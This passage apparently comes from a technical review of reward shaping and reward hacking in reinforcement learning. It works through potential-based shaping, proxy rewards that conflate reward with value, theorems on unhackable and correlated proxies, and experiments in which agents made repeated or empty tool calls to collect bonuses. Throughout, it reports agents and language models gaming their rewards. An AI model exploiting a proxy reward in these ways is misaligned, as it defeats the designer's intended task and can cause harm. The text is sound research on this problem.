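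### Why the guarantee does not cover harm

Under the theorem, whichever policy is best for the base reward stays best after shaping, even if it is harmful. In the version of the cleaning example with a discount factor of 0.9 and no step cost, the sweeper was worth 0.77 and the brush 0.50, because the base reward left out breakages. Suppose the designer adds a potential equal to the share of the floor that is clean, starting from 0 and returning to 0 when the episode ends. The robot now gets feedback as it works, but the two values are still 0.77 and 0.50. The shaping adds no error, but the robot still learns to prefer the harmful tool.

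The designer also cannot repair the base reward by putting the damage into the potential. Let $\Phi$ be −5 whenever something in the room is broken. A breakage then reduces the robot's reward by 4.5 at once, but every further step with the broken vase adds 0.5, and ending the episode adds 5. After discounting, these additions total exactly 4.5, so the robot loses nothing overall.

A penalty meant to change the robot's final choice therefore cannot be potential-based. If the designer considers avoiding breakages part of the job, the penalty belongs in the base reward. Potential-based shaping can then help the robot learn from the corrected reward without changing which policy is best.

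### What happens at the end of an episode

The guarantee also depends on the potential being 0 when the episode ends. Suppose the designer lets the search agent finish with a potential of 0.1. The agent then keeps the bonus, so the useless search is worth about 1.04 instead of 0.94, which again exceeds the direct answer's 0.95.

The mistake is easy to make because, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes, researchers very commonly break training into finite episodes, which may end in states with any potential. The paper credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that this can alter the best policy. It still keeps non-zero potentials at the end, accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the leftover term arises whether episodes have a fixed length or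 end at different times.

Shaping needs particular care with language models. According to Yang and colleagues, a model's episode ends when it produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a maximum length. With the usual discount factor of 1, any potential left at that point counts in full, however long the response was.

The effect of a constant step penalty also depends on whether the task ends. In a task that never ends, a penalty of $c$ per step lowers every policy's total discounted reward by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it doesn't change their ranking. This penalty is equivalent to potential-based shaping in which every state has the same potential $K = c/(1-\gamma)$, because the shaping term is then $\gamma K - K = -c$ on every step. For a penalty of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, $K$ is 0.5.

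If the episode ends after $T$ steps, however, the total discounted penalty is only $K(1-\gamma^T)$. This is about 0.234 for the brush, which takes six steps, and 0.095 for the sweeper, which takes two, so the step penalty gives the sweeper an advantage of about 0.14. If the robot had kept receiving the penalty of 0.05 per step indefinitely while parked in its charging dock, the total would have been 0.5 for both tools and the advantage would have vanished. To get the same neutrality in a task that ends, the designer would have to raise the penalty on the last step from 0.05 to 0.5, which is the discounted total for that step and all the idle steps that would have followed.

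A constant reward for every step has the opposite effect and favours long episodes. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the designer rewards the agent for each step it stays balanced, and these rewards can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, especially if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

A step penalty that reflects the value of time should change the ranking. But a designer who adds one only to speed up learning may wrongly assume that subtracting the same number on every step leaves the ranking unchanged.

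### Behaviour during learning

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how an agent behaves before finding it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that an agent that starts with all its value estimates at zero and receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose estimate for every action in state $s$ starts at $\Phi(s)$. If the agents choose actions by comparing these estimates, they also behave identically. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that the proof covers agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

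The potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is, and a good guess speeds up learning. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent had to cross a grid to the opposite corner. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so the researchers estimated the remaining steps as the distance divided by 0.8. They used the negative of that estimate as the potential. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time. If the potential equalled the best achievable return from every state, the shaped value of every state would be zero and the agent would have very little left to learn.

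A bad guess sends the agent to the wrong places and slows it down. Parr considers the damage limited because the best policy stays the same. That is fair in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real office breaks vases while it explores. A potential could encourage it to try the sweeper many times even if the base reward counts every breakage in full. Training may also stop before the robot has corrected its early preference.

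Early behaviour matters even more when two tools tie, as the brush and the sweeper did under an undiscounted outcome-only reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the tie, but it can affect which tool the robot comes to favour early on and then keeps using.

Neural networks add complications that the theorem does not cover. Adding the same constant to every non-terminal potential should not change which policy is best. Yet Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which shifting the potential made the shaping more effective. Their paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), therefore focuses on how to build potentials that guide a learning agent well.

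### Changing potentials and advice about actions

The designer's guess may improve as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change over time without altering the best policy, provided that the shaping term is

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is the potential in use when the agent leaves state $s$, and $\Phi_{k+1}$ is the one in use when it arrives in $s'$. The terms still cancel because each step subtracts exactly what the previous step added. Many training programs store and reuse past steps. Bahrpeyma explains that the proof no longer applies if such a program recalculates the arrival potential with a newer version but keeps the old departure potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep revising its potential throughout training, and sets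 the potential of terminal states to zero.

Designers often want to give advice about actions rather than states, such as a hint to use the brush. Wiewiora and colleagues made this possible with a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that depends on the action as well as the state. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, the learned value of each action is then too low by $\Phi(s,a)$. Since that amount differs between actions, the agent has to add it back before comparing them.

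If the robot chooses a tool without adding the potentials back to the learned values, the advice can have the opposite effect. In the original example, the brush was worth 0.65 and the sweeper 0.85. If the advice gives the brush a potential of 0.3 and the sweeper 0, the learned values are 0.35 and 0.85, so a robot that compares them directly favours the sweeper more strongly than before. Adding the potentials back gives 0.65 and 0.85. The advice can make the robot try the brush more often early in training, but it does not change which tool the robot finally prefers.

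Later researchers tried to convert any bonus into one that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a conversion in 2015, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can alter the best policy. Behboudian's group instead reduced the bonus gradually until it disappeared by the end of training. The 2025 paper's own method, as Bahrpeyma describes it, uses the agent's estimates to correct the bonus at each step so that it does not raise an action above one that is better under the base reward. These methods all aim to recover the best policy for the base reward, so they carry over any harm that the base reward ignores.

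### Use in training language-model agents

Potential-based shaping has no effect in group-based training that gives each attempt a single score. Without discounting, shaping that meets the terminal condition subtracts the prompt's potential from every score in the group, and this shared amount cancels when the attempts are compared. Shaping can help only if it credits each step separately.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does get an effect from scoring whole responses, but only by violating the terminal condition. Its potential is a learned score for the quality of the model's reasoning, with the bare question scored at zero, so the changes in potential add up to the score of the finished response. That total is the leftover term that the theorem requires to be zero, and it depends on what the model wrote, so the theorem does not support the paper's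 claim that the best policy is preserved. If a designer adds the total to a reward for correctness, two equally correct responses can earn different rewards.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies shaping turn by turn to models that answer questions using a search tool. After each stretch of reasoning and its tool call, the model earns a reward based on how much that turn raised the probability a second model, the teacher, assigns to the correct answer. A search that adds nothing useful should therefore earn about nothing. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method improved the average rate of exactly matching answers by 11.8% relative to PPO, a standard training method. The potential measures only progress towards the answer, so two tools that returned the same information would earn the same reward even if one of them exposed private records in the process.

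*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a similar difference to train one model to search for evidence that another model uses to answer a question. After each search, the answering model attempts the question with the evidence gathered so far, and the search model's reward is the change in the answer's score. Over an episode these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the method spreads the final reward over the turns instead of adding extra reward that later cancels out.

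Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a potential in *PGPO* to decide which actions in a failed attempt deserve credit. When several attempts reach the same observation, they use the average return from that point as its potential. An action then gets more credit if it leads to an observation from which other attempts went on to succeed. In a simulated household, one failed attempt to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet included opening the right cabinet. The method credited that step and marked down the detour that followed. They use the rescaled differences in potential in the policy update rather than in the reward, and they do not claim that this preserves the best policy.

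Some designers now ask a language model to write the shaping reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) objects that such rewards can change the best policy when the model specifies them wrongly, and proposes turning the model's feedback into a potential instead. It argues that any system trained on such feedback should use a potential or justify not doing so. A base reward that omits harm can justify not using one. If the language model's feedback indicates that a tool breaks things, a potential would encode this only as a temporary hint, whereas a lasting penalty could change which tool the agent finally prefers.

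## Why a nearly correct reward can still choose wrongly

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a small world where even a slight reward for useful steps, if not derived from a potential function, leads to the worst possible result. An older and more general theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) implies that almost any difference between a proxy and the true reward leaves some pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

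### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A state's reward is what the state is worth in itself, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. Having just run a search is worth little in itself, but it has value because it may lead to an answer. A proxy that rewards the search itself therefore rewards a step toward the goal as if it were the goal.

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. They define the value of a state, $V_*(s)$, by adding up the rewards that the best policy can expect from that state onwards, each minus the best possible average. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

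$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some $k$, and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At 0.01 the proxy is almost the true reward, and at 1 it is the value function.

The example world has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that chooses "move" there reaches the intermediate state with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise remains there. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From it, "move" always leads to the goal, while "stay" keeps the agent in place. The goal has a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy always moves, while the worst moves to the intermediate state and stays there, losing 1 on every step.

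Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 1%. The intended cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer sets the reward in the intermediate state to 5 instead of −1. The cycle earns 105 under this proxy, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, earning a true reward of −1 per step, and never reaches the goal.

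| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 5 | 97.06 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | 99.03 |

Only differences in value matter, so the value of the common state is set to 0 here. The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal is one step away. The proxy has moved only a little towards that value, with a degree of conflation of about 0.06.

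Even 5 is more than it takes. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that staying is best under a proxy whenever the intermediate state pays more than the common state and

$$\hat r_{\text{intermediate}} > \frac{\hat r_{\text{common}} + \epsilon\,\hat r_{\text{goal}}}{1+\epsilon}.$$

Here the right side is 0.99, so a proxy reward of 1 in the intermediate state would be enough to make the agent choose wrongly. That is an error of 2 in a reward that ranges from −1 to 100. In terms of conflation, the agent chooses wrongly once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02.

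The theorem generalises this example to any minimum degree of conflation $\beta$, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is best under the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof assumes $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which would require an $M$ of about 2,400 for the degree of conflation in the example. The proxy in the example already fails with an $M$ of 100, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

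The agent can collect the goal's reward only about once in 102 steps, but it can collect the small reward on every step. If the designer had instead used the values in the table as potentials, the agent would have earned 97.06 once for entering the intermediate state and nothing extra for staying there.

### A tool that is useful once

The intermediate state could mean that the agent has just called a useful tool. For example, suppose an agent maintains a hospital's computers, and there is a 1% chance of a fault at each step. When a fault occurs, the agent runs a diagnostic scan, which has a reward of -1, and then makes a repair, which has a reward of 100. Because repairs depend on scans, the designer adds a reward of 5 for each scan. "Stay" now means running the scan again, and the agent scans the same fault forever without repairing it.

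With a cost of 1 per scan, endless scanning is mostly waste, apart from the missing repairs. But the agent's choice depends only on the proxy, so it would be the same if every scan disrupted the wards and did 50 units of damage. The intended cycle would still be worthwhile, at 0.49 per step, while endless scanning would average −50. The scan would then be an acceptable tool when used once per fault and a harmful one when repeated, unlike the sweeper, which was the worse choice every time.

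The example shows how an agent can make a good tool harmful by overusing it. A designer who checks only whether each tool is safe to call could miss this. The example does not show an agent choosing the more dangerous of two tools that do the same job.

### Learning the same error from people

Many developers learn the reward from human choices instead of writing it by hand. A person sees two short recordings of an agent and picks the better one. The usual method assumes that the person adds up the rewards within each recording and tends to choose the higher total. It then fits a reward function that makes the observed choices likely.

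But people also look ahead. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that a person judges a recording by the rewards along the way plus the value of its last state. If two recordings start in the same state and last one step, the starting reward cancels out and the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The usual method wrongly treats those values as rewards. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, it learns the value function exactly, up to a constant.

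In the hospital example, the learned rewards would be 0, 97.06 and 99.03. Scanning forever would earn 97.06 per step, while the intended cycle would earn only about 1.92. The same result occurs even if the goal is not very valuable. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough. Longer recordings produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause the same problem.

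In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep collecting that reward there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. The ladder is a good example of a rewarded intermediate state, although the delay harmed nothing in the game. In a hypothetical example where delay does cause harm, an AI therapist trained on choices between transcripts keeps a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder practising short abstentions because a cured patient would stop coming.

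Human choices can still reveal what people want if the learner interprets them correctly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy (2024), showed that a learner that accounts for people looking ahead when they choose can infer a person's goals even if that person's beliefs about the future are wrong.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a different assumption, that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. Under that assumption, the usual method learns this shortfall, called the optimal advantage. In the three-state world, the advantage is −1.97 for staying in the intermediate state and 0 for moving on, so an agent rewarded with the advantage moves on. Apart from a constant, the optimal advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the value function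 as the potential. But according to Marklund and colleagues, agents did poorly in some tasks with a clear end when the learned advantage was only approximate.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer could optimise a proxy without any risk of making things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

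$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may fail to distinguish a better policy from a worse one. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is trivially unhackable because it ranks no policy above another.

Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. If the true reward doesn't give every policy in that set the same value, an unhackable proxy must either give them all the same value or rank them exactly as the true reward does.

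For example, suppose an agent has to free space on a shared server and can use one of three tools. The archiver compresses old files, the cleaner deletes temporary ones, and the wiper erases a whole folder, including files that colleagues need. Their true values are 3, 2 and 0, respectively. The designer gives a reward of 1 for using the archiver and no reward for using the others.

If the agent must settle on one tool, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse tool above a better one. If the agent can choose between tools at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that uses the archiver half the time and the wiper the other half has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5, while always using the cleaner has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 2.

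The designer could try to repair the proxy by giving the cleaner some reward while keeping the archiver at 1 and the wiper at 0. On that scale, the cleaner's true value is two thirds. If the designer sets its reward at 0.6, a policy that uses the archiver 63% of the time and the wiper 37% still scores higher than the cleaner on the proxy, even though its true value is lower. With any reward other than exactly two thirds, the proxy misranks the cleaner against some mixture of the archiver and the wiper. The proof for policies that can pick one plan at the outset and stick to it also compares each policy with mixtures of the best and the worst.

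This also shows how demanding the definition is. An agent that fully maximised the proxy with 0.6 for the cleaner would always use the archiver, which is the right choice, but the proxy still counts as hackable because of policies the agent might adopt before it learns to do so.

Skalse and colleagues considered relaxing the requirement to cover only policies close to the best, or only policies that choose one action almost every time, but neither change helps. For example, the original proxy rewards only use of the archiver, so an agent that always uses the cleaner gets a proxy reward of 0. If the agent replaces 1% of its cleaner calls with wipes and archiver calls in a ratio of nine to one, its proxy reward rises to 0.001, but its true value falls from 2 to 1.983. A language model that samples its tool calls is a stochastic policy, so the theorem applies to it even when it nearly always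 picks the same tool.

### When the agent must choose from a finite list

The result changes if the set of policies is finite, as it is when the agent always takes its top-rated tool. Three tools of different true value can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, and four of these rankings are unhackable. One matches the true ranking, and one treats all three tools as equal. The other two match the true ranking except that each ties two adjacent tools, the archiver and the cleaner in one and the cleaner and the wiper in the other.

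The choice between the last two proxies matters if a tool can fail. The proxy that ties the archiver with the cleaner keeps the agent away from the wiper whenever another tool is available, but the one that ties the cleaner with the wiper does so only while the archiver works. If the archiver is down, the agent gets the same reward for using the cleaner or the wiper and has no incentive to spare its colleagues' files, so even an unhackable proxy can lead to a harmful choice.

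Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite set with at least two distinguishable policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. The original claim fails, for example, when an agent only chooses between two tools of different value. A proxy can only rank the tools correctly, tie them or reverse them, so it must be equivalent to the true reward, trivial or hackable.

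Finite sets of policies also grow quickly. With three tools and ten situations in which to choose one, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, and an unhackable proxy must not reverse the ranking of any two. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. As a rule of thumb, they say, a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail that remains. The damage a powerful tool can do will seldom be minor enough to leave out under this rule.

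### Proxies that are accurate in ordinary use

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict to be useful and start from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy, and picks a measure that tracks the true reward under that behaviour. The paper therefore requires only a positive correlation, $r$, between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition.

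A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does little to stop an agent from choosing a rare and dangerous tool. Suppose the server agent's base policy uses the archiver 60% of the time, the cleaner 39.9% and the wiper 0.1%. The proxy scores the first two correctly, at 3 and 2, but gives the wiper 4 because it frees the most space. Under the base policy, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.97. Yet an agent that maximises the proxy always uses the wiper, and its average true reward falls from 2.60 to 0.

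Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy $\pi$ improves on the base policy $\pi_0$. Writing $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $R$ for the true reward and $\sigma$ for their standard deviations under the base policy, the bound is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

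The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is 0.67 for always using the archiver and 999 for always using the wiper. The bound guarantees that the archiver improves on the base policy by at least 0.62 standard deviations (the real gain is 0.81). For the wiper, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 5.35 standard deviations (the real loss is 5.23). A high proxy score is therefore good evidence for a tool that the base policy uses often, but poor evidence for one that it rarely uses. The bound does not apply to a tool that the base policy never uses.

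Their experiments include a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent gives insulin and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin, which is close to an efficiency penalty on a tool. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true return from about −73,000 under the base policy to −599,000, with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. In a traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed, the agent's cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. Both agents caused simulated harm by changing how they used their existing controls, not by switching to a more dangerous tool.

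One weakness of the definition is that it depends on how good the base policy is. If the cleaning robot starts out so clumsy that its true value is 0.1, switching to the sweeper, at 0.35, counts as an improvement rather than hacking, even though the brush would be worth 0.65.

A learned reward can pass a standard accuracy test and still have this problem. If the wiper accounts for one in 1,000 training examples, a learned reward can misjudge it by the full range of the scale and still have an average error of 0.1% of that range. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are realistic sets of training data for which the guarantee fails. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri (2025) explains that the error has to shrink in proportion to how often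 the rarest combination of state and action appears in the data. An agent that has many tools and faces many situations will have some extremely rare combinations.

### How far the theorems apply

The three-state world is unusual, and modest changes remove its problem. If the agent left the common state 10% of the time instead of 1%, staying in the intermediate state would be the best policy only if the reward there exceeded 9.1, so a reward of 5 would be harmless. Discounting can also help. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proxy return from the intermediate state is about 102 for moving on and 50 for staying, so the agent moves on. With a factor of 0.99, the returns are 203 and 500, and the agent stays.

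Limiting the number of turns reduces the damage but does not remove the incentive. Suppose an episode begins with a tool call and ends at the goal or after 30 turns, without discounting. The best policy under the proxy calls the tool 29 times and finishes on the last turn. Its true return is 71, compared with 99 for calling the tool once and then finishing immediately. Even never finishing has a higher proxy return than finishing immediately, 150 compared with 105.

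Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state world and that their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings. They expect problems where an agent can rarely return to a rewarding state but can easily repeat a valuable step that gives a below-average reward. Tool use often fits that description, since an agent can submit an answer once but call a search tool many times.

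Language models can show a similar pattern. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on mathematics problems, with a second model scoring each step. The standard method values a step by adding up the scores from that step onwards. Opening steps that only planned the solution scored well, so the models learned to write those steps without solving the problem, though this did no damage. Cheng and colleagues largely avoided the failure by using the lowest score instead of the sum, so that a run of good steps could not make up for a bad one.

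Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their definition even includes proxies that undervalue an excellent policy the agent would never discover. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Those proxies were deliberately flawed, so the figure does not show how often proxies built by ordinary designers lead to hacking.

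Real training also stops well short of a perfect maximum. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by optimising proxies to different degrees in thousands of small artificial worlds. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. In their geometric explanation, the agent can at first improve the proxy and the true reward together, but once it reaches the limits of what any policy can do, it can raise the proxy further only by changing direction, which may lower the true reward. Stopping early prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It also requires the designer to know roughly how far the proxy is from the true reward.

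A tool-using language model has shown the same rise and fall. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers, with another model grading each turn. At first the grades improved its tool use and led it to inspect the footage more. Later it made more and more redundant tool calls, and its grades kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. In three of the four types of task, the final model trained with a fixed weight on the grades scored lower than a model trained only on outcomes. It scored higher in the longest type, which involved sound and transitions, at 0.239 against 0.201. Reducing the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates raised that score to 0.293 and gave the best overall result.

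## Bonuses for calling a tool

A designer who wants an agent to use its tools can reward it for calling them. In several experiments, agents trained this way called their tools far more often than they needed to, or called them and ignored the results. The first failure is overuse and the second is empty use, as in tool-call hacking, and an agent can do either without the other. A chemistry agent overuses its tool if it looks up the same molecular weight ten times before reporting it, but the figure in its answer still comes from the tool. A research agent that runs one search and then answers from memory has made an empty call without overusing the tool.

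### How researchers measure the two failures

The simplest measure of overuse compares the number of calls with the number in a reference solution. If no reference exists, researchers can take the tool away and see whether the agent still succeeds. Guo, Yu and colleagues did this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) with DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write code to manipulate images and do calculations. They compared each agent with the same model forbidden to use tools and with another model trained to reason only in text. At least one of these also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. In one case, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote code that only reopened the photograph.

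This test shows whether the agent needed the tool, not whether it used the result. Someone who copies an answer from a calculator might have been able to do the sum on paper. To detect empty use, researchers have to interfere with the result. Guo and colleagues replaced the tool results with blanks and left the agent's requests in place. DeepEyesV2's score on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, fell only from 88.1 to 87.1. When they kept the results and deleted the requests, the score fell to 80.2, so on that test writing the request helped the model more than having the result did. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, blank results lowered the score from 52.2 to 48.0, so the model was evidently making some use of the results there.

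A method that uses fewer resources is to have a language model read the agent's record. In *PRIOR* (2026), the model judges whether the task and the evidence so far warranted a tool, and whether the agent correctly interpreted and used what the tool returned. Such a judge may take a passing reference to a result as proof that the agent relied on it. It also examines only attempts that contain a tool call, so it misses cases where the agent should have called a tool but did not.

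Guo and colleagues studied agents that were already trained, so their results cannot show whether a bonus caused the unnecessary calls. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the reward.

### An agent with a calculator and a store of facts

Srinivasan did so in *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project that used a small artificial environment called MultiToolEnv. Each episode is one task that requires arithmetic, looking up a fact, or both. At each step, the agent can think, call a calculator, search a store of 50 facts, or answer. Thinking has no effect except to use up a step. The agent fails the task if it has not answered after ten steps.

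The agent has to infer the type of task from the numbers and names in the input. If it answers without the right tool, it succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With the right tool, or both tools on a mixed task, it almost always succeeds.

Srinivasan compared three rewards. For each one, he trained three agents from different random starting points (seeds) and tested them on 200 new episodes. The agents were small neural networks with about 6,000 parameters, not language models.

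| Reward | What the agent earned | Accuracy | Calls per episode | Cost-adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 for a correct answer, −0.01 per step | 99.7% | 1.32 | 0.865 |
| Call cost | The same, and −0.05 per tool call | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.885 |
| Matching bonus | As for outcome only, plus 0.1 per call that suited the task and −0.05 per call that did not | 98.0% | 8.09 | 0.171 |

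The agents did not train on the cost-adjusted reward, which is accuracy minus 0.1 for each tool call. An agent that answered every question without calling a tool scored 0.535 on this measure. The agents with the matching bonus scored much lower, even though they answered 98% of the questions correctly.

Srinivasan also describes the outcome-only agents as overusing their tools, but they did so only slightly. A comparison program that knew the type of each task and always ran the right tools averaged 1.30 calls per episode, because mixed tasks need two. The outcome-only agents made about as many. Some of their calls were on easy tasks, where the tool raised the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points, roughly the amount the cost-adjusted measure deducts for each call.

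Another of the project's measures, the rate of unnecessary calls, did not detect the problem. It was zero for the agents that made 8.1 calls per episode, but 17% for a program that always used the calculator once. The measure evidently counts calls to the wrong tool but not repeated calls to the right one.

### Why repeated calls paid

Like the bonus for every search in the earlier example, the matching bonus rewards repeated calls, even though each step here carries a penalty. Once the agent has called the right tool, calling it again adds 0.1 and incurs a step penalty of 0.01, for a net gain of 0.09. With the same discount factor of 0.99, delaying the answer reduces its value by about 0.01, so each repeat gains the agent about 0.08.

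For a task that needs only one tool, the discounted return from making $n$ matching calls and then answering correctly is

$$V(n) = 0.09\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1}) + 0.99^n \times 0.99 = 9 - 8.01 \times 0.99^n.$$

Calling the tool once and then answering gives a return of 1.07, while calling it nine times and then answering gives 1.68. A tenth call would use up the last step, leaving no time to answer, and reduce the return to 0.86. The best plan is therefore to call the tool nine times and answer on the last step. The trained agents came close to this, averaging 8.1 calls in episodes of 9.1 steps.

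The ten-step limit also explains why accuracy stayed high. At the last step, the agent must choose between another call, worth 0.09, and an answer, worth almost 1. Without a limit, the agent would get the most reward by never answering, as in the search example.

A much smaller bonus would have had the same effect, since any bonus above about 0.02 more than offsets the step penalty and the delay from another call. Giving the bonus only once per episode would stop the repeated calls but, as in the search example, could still encourage an unneeded first call.

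As with the hospital scan, the agents would have had the same reason to repeat a call that did damage. But Srinivasan's tools were a calculator and a store of facts, which did no damage however often the agents used them.

### From overuse to never using a tool

Srinivasan also varied the charge for each call, in separate training runs with no bonus.

| Charge per call | Accuracy | Calls per episode | Cost-adjusted reward |
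|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 1.29 | 0.870 |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 1.02 | 0.880 |
| 0.10 | 97.5% | 0.81 | 0.894 |
| 0.20 | 97.3% | 0.81 | 0.892 |
| 0.30 | 92.5% | 0.60 | 0.866 |
| 0.50 | 72.7% | 0.22 | 0.704 |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 0 | 0.535 |

The agents first stopped using tools on the tasks where tools helped least. At a penalty of 0.10, they called tools only on medium and hard tasks. At 0.50 they called them only on hard tasks, and at 1.00 they never called them, even though this meant failing about 91% of the hard tasks.

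Whether an agent uses tools also depends on how many calls the task needs. On medium tasks, the right tools raise the chance of success by 0.5. At a charge of 0.30 per call, one call is worth making, but a mixed task needs two, for a total charge of 0.60. An agent that used tools only on the unmixed tasks, about two thirds of the total, would average 0.67 calls per medium task, and the trained agents averaged 0.71. The same happened on hard tasks at a charge of 0.50, where the tools add 0.9 but the total charge for two calls is 1.00. The agents averaged 0.68 calls on those tasks.

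The charge of 0.10 produced the best cost-adjusted reward, partly because Srinivasan defined that measure to deduct 0.1 per call. A different deduction would give a different optimum. Srinivasan notes that the result also depends on the chosen success rates and on the cost of a tool.

In a simpler version of the environment, every task required exactly one correct call. Penalties of up to 0.50 made no difference because the agents were making no extra calls, and a penalty of 1.00 again stopped them from calling at all. The matching bonus still led to repeated calls, so an agent can learn to repeat calls to collect a bonus even when the task clearly requires only one.

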